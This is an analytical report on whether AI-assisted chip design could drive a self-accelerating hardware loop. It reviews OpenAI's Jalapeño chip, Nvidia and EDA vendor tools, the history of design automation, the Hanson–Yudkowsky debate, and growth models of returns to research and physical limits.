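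SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues list several reasons for caution:

- They did not run their full set of benchmarks. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no further turns. Agents hold much longer exchanges, which strain other parts of the system.
- The models were not the newest or largest open ones, which are harder to get running on a new chip.
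- Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer kind of memory than the GB200 and GB300 have. Nvidia's Rubin, which also uses HBM4, is a fairer rival and was already beginning to reach customers.

Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with the figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, and the two were about level on cost. Only Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. When the GB300 used a similar technique, Jalapeño's lead over it on DeepSeek R1 narrowed from 1.7 to 1.5 times, according to ServeTheHome.

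Jalapeño is therefore competitive with the best chips available, which is unusual for a first attempt. But its performance is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because the newer memory, a modern 3-nanometre process and an architecture designed only for running language models could account for most of the gain. The two area reductions are the clearest measured effects of AI on the hardware, and they are much smaller than the chip's overall advantage.

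### Nvidia's internal tools

Nvidia has used AI to help design its own chips for longer than OpenAI has, mostly on small, repetitive tasks. In 2021 its researchers described PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning program that designs adders and similar circuits. Its best 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than an equally fast one from a leading EDA tool. Nvidia said in 2022 that its Hopper generation of AI chips contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. As with Jalapeño, these figures do not show how much the whole chip improved, because each circuit is tiny.

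Another program, NVCell, draws the layouts of standard cells, the basic logic gates from which engineers build larger circuits. Nvidia needs a new set whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, said in 2022 that this had taken about ten people most of a year, but that a couple of GPUs could now complete 92 percent of the cells in a few days. People still had to do the rest. This is one of the largest labour savings that any chip company has reported, but companies do this job only once for each process, not for every chip they design.

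Nvidia has published scores for its language model ChipNeMo on individual tasks, but no comparison of how long whole projects took with and without it.

### Agents from the EDA companies

Most chip designers will get AI through the companies that sell their design software, and those companies claim very large gains for their newest agents. Leodex's *Cadence ChipStack AI Super Agent cuts chip verification from weeks to hours* (2026) reports Cadence's claim that a fully autonomous agent checks RTL 40 times faster, cutting a five-week process to less than a day. Cadence announced the agent in June 2026 and planned only early access for the second half of the year, so the figure cannot reflect wide use by customers. A month later, Synopsys claimed a 50-fold speed-up for its own verification agent, also in an announcement. Siemens advertised a tenfold productivity gain for its AI layout software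 in 2025.

Customers have reported smaller gains, mainly from an earlier kind of tool. Synopsys's DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for ordinary layout software, and the company said in February 2023 that customers had used it for 100 commercial tape-outs. The memory manufacturer SK hynix reported a 15 percent reduction in the area of logic cells on one project, which made the chip 5 percent smaller. STMicroelectronics said it could explore design options more than three times as productively. Synopsys chose which customers to quote, and neither result measures how much sooner a product was ready.

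These tools leave the underlying layout algorithms in place and use AI to operate them. Thomas Andersen, who leads AI work at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to improve the core algorithms with reinforcement learning had not really worked. His statement fits the San Diego team's results for AlphaChip, though Synopsys is a competitor. It also suggests that AI agents will depend on conventional EDA software for some time, and that its running time will limit the speedup.

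### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, whose stated aim is to pursue the chip technology loop directly. They want to speed up existing design work first and then automate much more of the process, so that companies without large chip teams can have their own designs. In January 2026, investors put in $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

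The funding shows that investors take the loop seriously, but it does not show that the loop works. Ricursive does not seem to have published a finished chip or a measured comparison with existing tools. The dispute over AlphaChip makes such a comparison especially important, and the San Diego team has released the designs, scripts and competing results that Ricursive would need to make one.

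## What fifty years of computer-aided chip design show

AI is the latest addition to a feedback loop that began in the 1970s, when engineers started to design chips with software that ran on earlier chips. People directed the work throughout, so this history is the closest precedent for steps 4 and 5 of the argument.

### Four jobs that software took over

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. An engineer drew its layout by hand, and technicians cut the shapes out of red plastic film to make the masks. During the 1970s, chip companies moved this work onto computer graphics systems, where a drafter could copy a shape instead of cutting it again. They also wrote programs to check the drawings against the factory's rules. Engineers used the time they saved to draw bigger chips.

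Placement and routing followed once companies had standardised logic gates as small cells of equal height, which software could arrange in rows and connect. In 1983 researchers at IBM introduced simulated annealing, with chip placement as one of their first examples. Google's critics later tested this method against AlphaChip. Engineers still had to choose every gate, and on large chips that became the slow step.

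Logic synthesis automated much of that choice. Until the late 1980s, most engineers drew circuit diagrams gate by gate. Synopsys, founded in 1986, sold a program that translated register-transfer-level (RTL) code into gates, so a few lines could replace pages of diagrams. Designs soon grew to millions of gates.

Bigger designs were much harder to check. A circuit with 128 inputs has 2^128 possible input patterns, far too many to test one by one. Engineers wrote faster simulators and built special computers to run them. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists two such machines, from 1985 and 1990, among Dally's projects. In 1994 customers found a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor. The fault cost Intel $475 million, and chip companies began to rely more on mathematical proof. Even so, verification has grown to about half of project time.

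These tools greatly raised engineers' output. According to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a transcript of another talk by Dally, designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, or roughly 70 million per person-year. A handful of engineers designed the 4004 in about a year, at a rate of fewer than 1,000 transistors per person-year. This comparison overstates the gain, because a GPU contains many copies of the same blocks. Despite the gain, the labour needed to design one chip rose about a thousandfold.

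In the late 1990s the industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 percent a year and designers' productivity by 21 percent. Wong and colleagues recently gave similar figures of 50 and 20 percent. At these more recent rates, complexity grows 58-fold in ten years and productivity sixfold, so a team that designed everything from scratch would have to be nine times as large. Companies avoid much of this growth in team size by reusing blocks from earlier designs.

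Design costs also rose. Even when heavily discounted for exaggeration, the 2018 estimates from International Business Strategies imply that the cost of a design more than doubled between the 16- and 5-nanometre generations. Costs would have risen much further without better tools. The industry's 2011 roadmap estimated that a chip for a portable device cost about $40 million to design, but would have cost billions with the methods of 1993.

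Automation therefore made any given chip much cheaper to design, and companies responded by designing more complicated ones. If AI agents have the same effect, they will mainly lead to better chips, and design budgets will change little.

### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden leap in ability. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions help others invent more, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

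Chips were an obvious test case because engineers had used each generation of computers to design the next. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years, had held for decades. One commenter, Tim Tyler, argued that Moore's law was therefore already a process of repeated self-improvement. Hanson argued more generally that each factor in a loop can help the next to grow without growth ever speeding up. On this view, EDA is a reason to doubt an explosion, because decades of recursion produced only steady exponential growth.

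Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that this loop was weak because people were still the slow step. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not take apart. He guessed that the next doubling would take 17 or 19 months instead of 18. If so, faster computers could not be the main reason for Moore's law.

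A former Intel engineer disagreed in the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He estimated that design time would shrink nearly in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. In practice, cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. But he conservatively assumed that the extra computing power would not improve manufacturing processes, since much of that work requires physical experiments. Because the process limits the number of transistors, Intel would probably have used the faster cycles to try more radical designs.

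Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily Intel depended on physical simulation. He then asked whether Moore's law would slow, since single-processor speeds had already stopped rising and the engineer had said that clusters of processors were a poor substitute. In 2013 Yudkowsky reported that transistor density was still on trend, nine years after single-processor speeds had levelled off. This suggests that manufacturing progress did not depend closely on the speed of engineers' computers, though better software and parallel machines may have partly compensated.

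Tyler objected to the test for a different reason, arguing that taking new computers away from Intel alone would miss most of the loop, because Intel's chips also help the people who write its software, design its other equipment and share knowledge online. This is a fair criticism, but it does not change Yudkowsky's main point, because all those people still thought at the same speed however fast their computers became.

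### Researchers who run on their own chips

To show what a strong loop would look like, Yudkowsky imagined chip researchers who are programs running on the chips they improve. In the simplest version, from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the first doubling of computer speed takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take nine calendar months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. If the doublings continue in this pattern, their times add up to 36 months, by which point speed would be infinite.

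The same reasoning works as an equation. Let t be calendar time and y the amount of time that the researchers have experienced. If computer speed grows exponentially with the researchers' own time, and that time passes in proportion to computer speed, then

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

The constant C is the date at which y becomes infinite. With human researchers, y and t grow at the same rate, so the equation and an ordinary exponential in calendar time fit the history of Moore's law equally well.

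Yudkowsky used this example to show how much changes when the workers themselves get faster. If researchers ran 64 times as fast as people, a stall in chip progress lasting ten years of research time would take only about eight weeks of calendar time. He did not offer the example as a forecast. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, and robots, instruments, investors and customers would have to speed up along with the researchers.

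Hanson objected that the model leaves out the usual parts of even the simplest economic growth models. Yudkowsky himself noted a further difficulty in 2013, which is that many different assumptions about how difficult the next improvement is and how much knowledge it requires would fit the same history. Transistor counts are easy to measure, but nobody can measure either of these. He answered that chips would have to become much harder to improve at exactly the moment AI took over the research, which would be a strange coincidence.

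Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about what the history can show, because fifty years in which people remained the slow step are weak evidence about what would happen if AI replaced them. But the thought experiment also removes the other slow steps. Even if a fast AI replaced every chip engineer, a factory would still need months to process a wafer, and experiments on new materials would still take time.

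The word "explosion" also exaggerates the difference between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's forecasts. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that AI could eventually make the world economy double in a month to a year. They mainly disagreed about whether one system could improve fast enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

### What each doubling cost in research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found, in a result both sides can use, that doubling chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper calculated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by skilled workers' wages, so the number also reflects spending on equipment. Density kept growing by about 35 percent a year, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before.

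Many readers conclude from this that progress in chips must run down. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) draw a much more optimistic lesson from similar history in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They estimate that each doubling of cumulative research effort, counting all inputs to hardware research, has recently doubled computation per dollar about five times. They call this number r, the returns to research.

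Both findings can be true because Bloom and colleagues measured how much more effort it took to keep the same percentage growth, while Davidson and colleagues compared the growth in effort with the resulting growth in computing. Carl Shulman, who did an early version of this analysis with Intel data, explained the connection to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Over roughly the period in which research effort rose 18-fold, computation per dollar rose about a millionfold. That is 20 doublings of computation per dollar for a little over four doublings of effort, or 4.8 for each doubling of effort. The calculation uses yearly effort, which grows in the same proportion as cumulative effort if research has long been growing at a steady rate.

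Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* adds that the later researchers had a much bigger job. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling had to add as much density as all the earlier ones combined. By that measure, an 18-fold increase in effort is surprisingly small. Yudkowsky credits Shulman with the similar point that if research had needed to grow as fast as computing power, Intel would have had to employ 343 million people.

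Extra computing power does not create more human researchers, so companies have to hire them, but it could create more AI researchers. With a millionfold increase in computing power, a company could run about a million times as many copies of the same AI, when the work required only 18 times as many researchers. Shulman argues that rising difficulty would use up about one in every four or five doublings of computing power, and the rest could speed up the research, but only as long as nothing else the researchers need becomes scarce. The growth equation that uses r makes this argument exact.

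The figure of 5 is rough. It comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, in which computation per dollar grew by about 25 percent a year while spending on hardware research, after inflation, grew by about 5 percent. Davidson describes the numbers in that part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Davidson and colleagues then adjust the estimate several times:

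| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| All inputs to hardware research | about 5 |
| Count only mental work, assumed to be 60 percent of inputs | about 3 |
| Add the benefit of training more capable models on the better chips | about 6 |
| Allow for the easiest improvements running out | about 4 |
| Allow for physical limits | lower, but probably above 1 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, a 65 percent chance that the chip technology loop could push r above 1 on its own, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

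The adjustment in the second row assumes that more mental work can partly replace laboratories, test wafers and prototype machines. If it cannot, a millionfold increase in AI researchers would leave most of them waiting for experiments, and r for mental work alone would fall well below 3. There is little historical evidence on this question, because companies increased their staff and their equipment together.

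Another problem is that chip companies planned around Moore's law. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have raised or lowered its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, which would make progress look smooth even if the underlying difficulty changed unevenly. An average over forty years could then hide a recent sharp fall in returns to research.

### Design and manufacturing in NVIDIA's gains

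Davidson and colleagues' estimate covers everyone from chip designers to the makers of factory equipment. Agents like those in the earlier sections do only design work, so it matters how much of the gain came from design. Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's progress is the clearest available. It begins in 2012 and compares single GPUs by the highest rate at which they can run a trained model. The first column of figures comes from his 2023 talk and the second from *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). The last column converts the second into shares on a logarithmic scale.

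| Source of gain | 2012 to 2023 | 2012 to 2024 | Share, 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip area | none | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | 4,800× (Dally rounds to 5,000×) | 100% |

Shorter number formats gave the largest gain. In 2012 NVIDIA's GPUs stored each number in 32 bits, and its latest can use four. Multiplying two numbers means combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy each multiplication uses to about a quarter.

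Complex instructions helped by spreading each instruction's fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single multiplication and addition. NVIDIA then added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and the overhead has fallen to about 11 percent of the energy used for the arithmetic.

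Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's chips can do this when half of the numbers in a model are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, which doubles the effective rate. The last factor of two came from joining two of the largest dies a factory can print into one GPU, which is more powerful but uses twice as much silicon.

On these figures, manufacturing accounts for only about an eighth of the gain. A generation ago, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, engineers could largely rely on smaller transistors to make chips faster. Manufacturing's small share is encouraging for the chip argument, because design is the part of the work that AI could automate without building anything.

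However, the breakdown understates the contribution of manufacturing, because Dally measured only the improvement in performance per watt. Smaller transistors also allowed NVIDIA to fit more of them on a chip. The 2012 GPU had about 7 billion transistors, while the 2022 model, the H100, had 80 billion on a die less than 50% larger. NVIDIA needed many of them for the circuits that carry out the complex instructions. Some of the credit for the gain from number formats also belongs to AI researchers rather than chip designers, since the researchers had to find ways to keep models accurate with fewer bits.

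The thousandfold rise in this peak rate also does not mean every model runs a thousand times faster. It compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2023, and counts a doubling from sparsity that many models cannot use because they do not have enough zeros in the right places. Dally says performance per watt improved 1,250-fold by 2024, so about a factor of four in the 5,000-fold gain came from using more power.

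### Which gains are nearly used up

Complex instructions have almost no more to give. Removing the remaining 11 percent overhead entirely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

Number formats are also close to a limit. NVIDIA has halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to four, and only two halvings remain before each number is a single bit. In an older report in the trade publication The Next Platform, Dally doubted that the format for running models would go much below four bits, because accuracy suffers. He later told the publication that even switching from eight bits to four makes accuracy drop sharply if nothing else changes.

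NVIDIA's engineers got around part of this problem by giving each small group of numbers its own scale and choosing the range of values more carefully. Their four-bit format is now about as accurate as an ordinary six-bit one, according to the *NUS120* transcript. So a new idea can move a limit that looks firm, and AI might find more such ideas, but no format can use fewer than one bit per number.

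Future chips could gain more from sparsity by exploiting models in which more than half of the numbers are zeros, or by also skipping zeros in the intermediate results. Smaller transistors still help, but Dally considers Moore's law largely dead. He says wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the "28-nanometre" and "4-nanometre" processes, although the names suggest a factor of seven.

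In November 2024 Dally expected about another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. At its average pace over the previous 12 years, NVIDIA would achieve all of that gain in about four years. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models, which would not require new chips.

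## Models of AI that improves its own chips

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, each doubling takes the researchers half as long as the one before, because improvements don't get harder to find. Economists use a more general equation in which they can get harder. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Davidson and Epoch AI have both built models of AI progress on it.

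### The growth equation

Let A be the performance of the best chip at a given cost, and R the research effort per year. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as chips get better. λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β. Growth therefore slows as chips improve unless research effort rises.

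Suppose people do the research and their effort grows by 5 percent a year. The rate of chip improvement then settles where the two effects cancel, at λ/β times 5 percent. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. With r = 5, chips improve by 25 percent a year, as in Davidson's historical figures.

Now suppose AI does all the research and runs on the chips it designs. Chips that are twice as fast can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's example has λ = 1 and β = 0.

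The table shows how long each doubling takes if λ = 1 and the first takes 24 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| 1.2 | 24 months | 21.4 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 24 months | 28.5 | 33.9 |

With r = 5, the doubling times add up to 56 months, at which point the equation gives infinite performance. With r = 1.2, they add up to 220 months, more than 18 years. Progress accelerates in both cases. But at r = 1.2, the second doubling is only 2.6 months shorter than the first, and ordinary variation between chip generations could hide the change.

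Human population growth once accelerated in a similar way. Davidson and colleagues point out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. A larger population found better ways to produce food, which supported more people. Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration in AI to end as well, because r must eventually fall below 1.

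### A year in the factory

The equation assumes that a better chip is available as soon as someone has designed it, but manufacturers also need time to make enough of the new chips to matter. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips was doubling about every 12 months when Davidson and colleagues wrote in March 2025, so they estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would take roughly a year. The delay could be shorter if AI companies used the new chips for their largest training runs first.

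Suppose each doubling takes the research time in the table plus a fixed 12 months of manufacturing. With r = 5, the first three rounds take 36, 25.8 and 19.9 months, and the tenth takes 12.2. However fast the research becomes, a round can't take less than 12 months, so the explosion turns into steady growth of one doubling a year. With r = 1.2, the first three rounds take 36, 33.4 and 31 months.

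This floor sets a minimum length for each round but doesn't limit the size of the improvement. If the AI researchers kept working while the factory was busy, later rounds could each bring much more than one doubling. Progress could then keep accelerating, but it could no longer become infinite at a finite date, because every increase in research effort would have to wait for the chips to arrive. AI might also shorten the manufacturing time, but that would require changes to physical processes as well as designs.

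### The assumptions behind the equation

The example depends on five assumptions:

- AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they will hold up the rest.
- The number of chips stays the same, AI companies replace them all at once, and chip research always gets the same share of them.
- Better chips only allow more AI researchers to run. This is pessimistic, because developers could also use the chips to train more capable ones.
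- r stays constant, however close chips come to physical limits.
- Research effort consists entirely of mental work, so it can grow as fast as computing power.

The last assumption is the weakest, because faster chips do not produce more laboratories or test wafers. If the equipment stays fixed, Davidson and colleagues' adjustment for mental work lowers λ from 1 to 0.6 and r from 5 to 3, so the doublings take 24, 18.2 and 13.8 months. This calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit.

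Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, published by Open Philanthropy, does limit how much AI labour can speed up hardware research. It assumes that machines and equipment do a fixed share of research tasks, which neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up this research by about 100 times. With r = 5, growth would peak at about 40 times its starting rate if the limit were a hundredfold, and at 3.6 times if it were fivefold. In either case, each doubling after the peak would take 15 percent longer than the last. Nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth, and the difference between them matters more than small changes in r.

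Equipment limits chip design less than it limits manufacturing research. A design team's main instruments are computers running simulations, and these computers get faster as chips improve. A loop that covered only design could therefore achieve a good deal, although Dally's breakdown suggests that some of the biggest gains from design are almost used up.

### The software, chip technology and chip production loops

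Chips are one of three inputs that AI could improve. The table summarises Davidson and colleagues' very rough estimates for each loop. "Room" is how much the loop could increase effective compute before it reaches physical limits.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
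| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 |

The loops with the longest delays have the best odds of accelerating. This is possible because acceleration only means that each step takes less time than the last, so a loop can start very slowly and still accelerate. For chip production, the argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in robot design pushes r higher.

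The odds for software are lower because the estimates of r are close to 1. They range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Davidson and colleagues cite an overall estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), which already takes into account limited compute for experiments.

When loops run together, their values of r add up. Two loops with r = 0.6 would each slow down alone but accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 percent for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be 82.5 percent. The 75 percent estimate is lower, which makes sense because the same obstacle could affect both loops. For example, greater intelligence might hardly help with research that is already limited by something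 other than thinking. None of these estimates account for regulation or conflict, and Davidson and colleagues describe the note explaining them as rough.

They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. AI companies can generate training data by watching their own researchers work, while much of the knowledge about chips belongs to specialists at other companies. Chip work is also more varied, and harder to score automatically because hardware experiments take place in the physical world. AI companies are also likely to start with software because automating it benefits them sooner.

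The point about scoring is strong for manufacturing research but weaker for design. Simulators and proof software already give agents feedback on RTL, which is why agents have made so much progress there. Davidson and colleagues also note that a factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, whereas ASML must build and install an improved lithography machine before the factory can use it. AI may therefore automate chip design well before the rest of chip technology.

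### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the estimates of room for improvement. For chips, it begins with Landauer's limit, a law of physics that limits computers to erasing about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule. If a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for an improvement of between six and seven orders of magnitude. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle go further, but nobody has built a competitive one.

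Most of this room for improvement lies beyond present technology. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled chips built from today's kind of transistor. They added up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires between them, trying many plausible values for each. The typical limit was 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12, so there is an even chance that chips of this kind will stop improving before they are 200 times as efficient. The plausible range for the limit is 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, and newer chips have already achieved some of that gain.

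Other evidence also suggests that the present technology is well advanced. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, Moore's law has already stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure of performance used.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute. A 200-fold improvement in chips would therefore provide about three quarters of such a jump. Reaching Landauer's limit would provide about two jumps, but it would require a different kind of computer. Past returns to research on ordinary chips are a poor guide to how quickly AI could invent such a computer.

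The limit also changes the result of the growth equation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its model of AI and the economy, multiplies the growth rate by the share of room for improvement that remains, counted in doublings. A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings, so each doubling uses up about 13 percent of the room. With r = 5, growth would peak after nearly six doublings, at about six times its starting rate, and then decline to zero. With r = 1.2, it would decline from the start, because the feedback adds only 12 percent to the growth rate per doubling. On these assumptions, progress in ordinary chips would accelerate only if r were above about 1.23. If r is around 4, as Davidson and colleagues think, acceleration is still likely, but it would not last long.

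The estimate for software is much more speculative. Forethought assumes that training an AI as capable as the best people would take 10^29 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a lifetime of human learning. Training would therefore have to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning. Forethought adds another four to ten for improvements beyond human efficiency, because human brains learn from poor data and evolved under biological constraints. This gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

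The starting point already looks doubtful. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If a model as capable as the best people needed only that many, software would have room to improve by nine orders of magnitude instead of 12, which is still much more room than chips have.

For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI could use about 100 times its present share of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would increase the energy available to AI about 300,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude, though that matters little for the next few generations of chips.

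### Models with spending and partial automation

The growth equation treats chips in isolation and has AI take over all the research at once. Davidson's 2023 model drops both simplifications. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of software quality, computation per dollar, and dollars spent.

The model then estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20 percent of mental work to AI that can automate all of it. Davidson guesses that this takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, but considers anything from ten to 100 million times plausible. AI gradually takes over more research tasks along the way. If it automates a share x of the tasks, research output rises by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3. The lower figure applies if AI only replaces the people who did those tasks and they move to the remaining ones. The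 higher figure applies if companies run unlimited amounts of AI. Automating half of the tasks would make research two to eight times as productive, far less than full automation would.

Using Davidson's best guesses, the transition takes about 12 years without help from AI and five years with it. The median across many simulations is about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a shorter mathematical account, gives a median of 3.6 years. In the model, automated research therefore speeds up the transition substantially, but the size of the speed-up is very uncertain.

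Better chips contribute little to the growth of effective compute at first. Before AI speeds up the research, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Computation per dollar initially doubles every three years, which accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.7. Most of the rest comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson also assumes that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years before investment picks up. More recent estimates put its growth at around sixfold a year, so his model probably gives software too small a role.

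GATE also uses the growth equation, but measures research effort in money. In the model, a better algorithm immediately improves every chip in use, while a better chip design improves only the chips that companies buy afterwards. Existing hardware loses about 30 percent of its capacity a year, and costs rise steeply if companies expand quickly. An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's income to invest to maximise people's consumption over time.

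In a revenue loop, more chips let companies run more AI workers, whose earnings pay for more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, argues that this is already happening, since leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Such a loop could work even if people designed all the chips. The GATE model does not track whether people or AI do the research, so its results cannot show how much automated chip design would add.

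Epoch AI reports that, in its model, investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world output and economic growth could reach 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year. But the default settings immediately devote 20 percent of world output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the results depend on these assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

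Epoch AI later ran a version of the model in which investors are uncertain and workers cannot easily change jobs. *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes that explosive growth could occur in more scenarios than Epoch AI had previously thought. It acknowledges that no such model can include every bottleneck, but warns against adding bottlenecks until the model gives the desired answer. For the chip argument, the models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting dates.

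### Whether software makes chips irrelevant at first

Even if the chip technology loop works, software may improve so much faster that better chips hardly matter for several years. An AI company could train four new models, at three months each, in the year it takes to make a new stock of chips. And if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, they will provide a 200-fold gain in three years, even if the pace doesn't increase. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu think ordinary chips can probably improve only that much more in total.

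Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models AI improving its own software while compute stays fixed. According to 80,000 Hours, it finds that AI would most likely make about three years of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth. The model therefore suggests that software progress could accelerate without better chips, but it cannot show how much progress better chips would add.

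Software progress has its own delays, since new models take months to train and researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025) identify possible ways around both problems in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* If these fail, better chips will matter sooner. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, software improves about 1,000-fold before its progress slows, and better chips then drive most further progress.

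OpenAI's figures suggest that AI has automated a good deal of software research but is still far from doing all of it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

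The 46 percent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI has automated. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human help, and that researchers delegated little high-level planning. The low success rate on inference code, which is closer to hardware than most AI research, fits the view that AI will master chip work later. But OpenAI's engineers got good results from Codex when programming Jalapeño, so the difficulty varies by chip or task.

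The doubling since March still suggests that software research will be largely automated before chip technology is. The chip loop would then contribute later, but chips would still matter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's view that compute could become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If agents can propose a thousand times as many experiments, the number of chips available to run them will largely determine how fast research goes. Extra compute would also increase the benefit of every later software improvement, because the two multiply.

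### What experts expect

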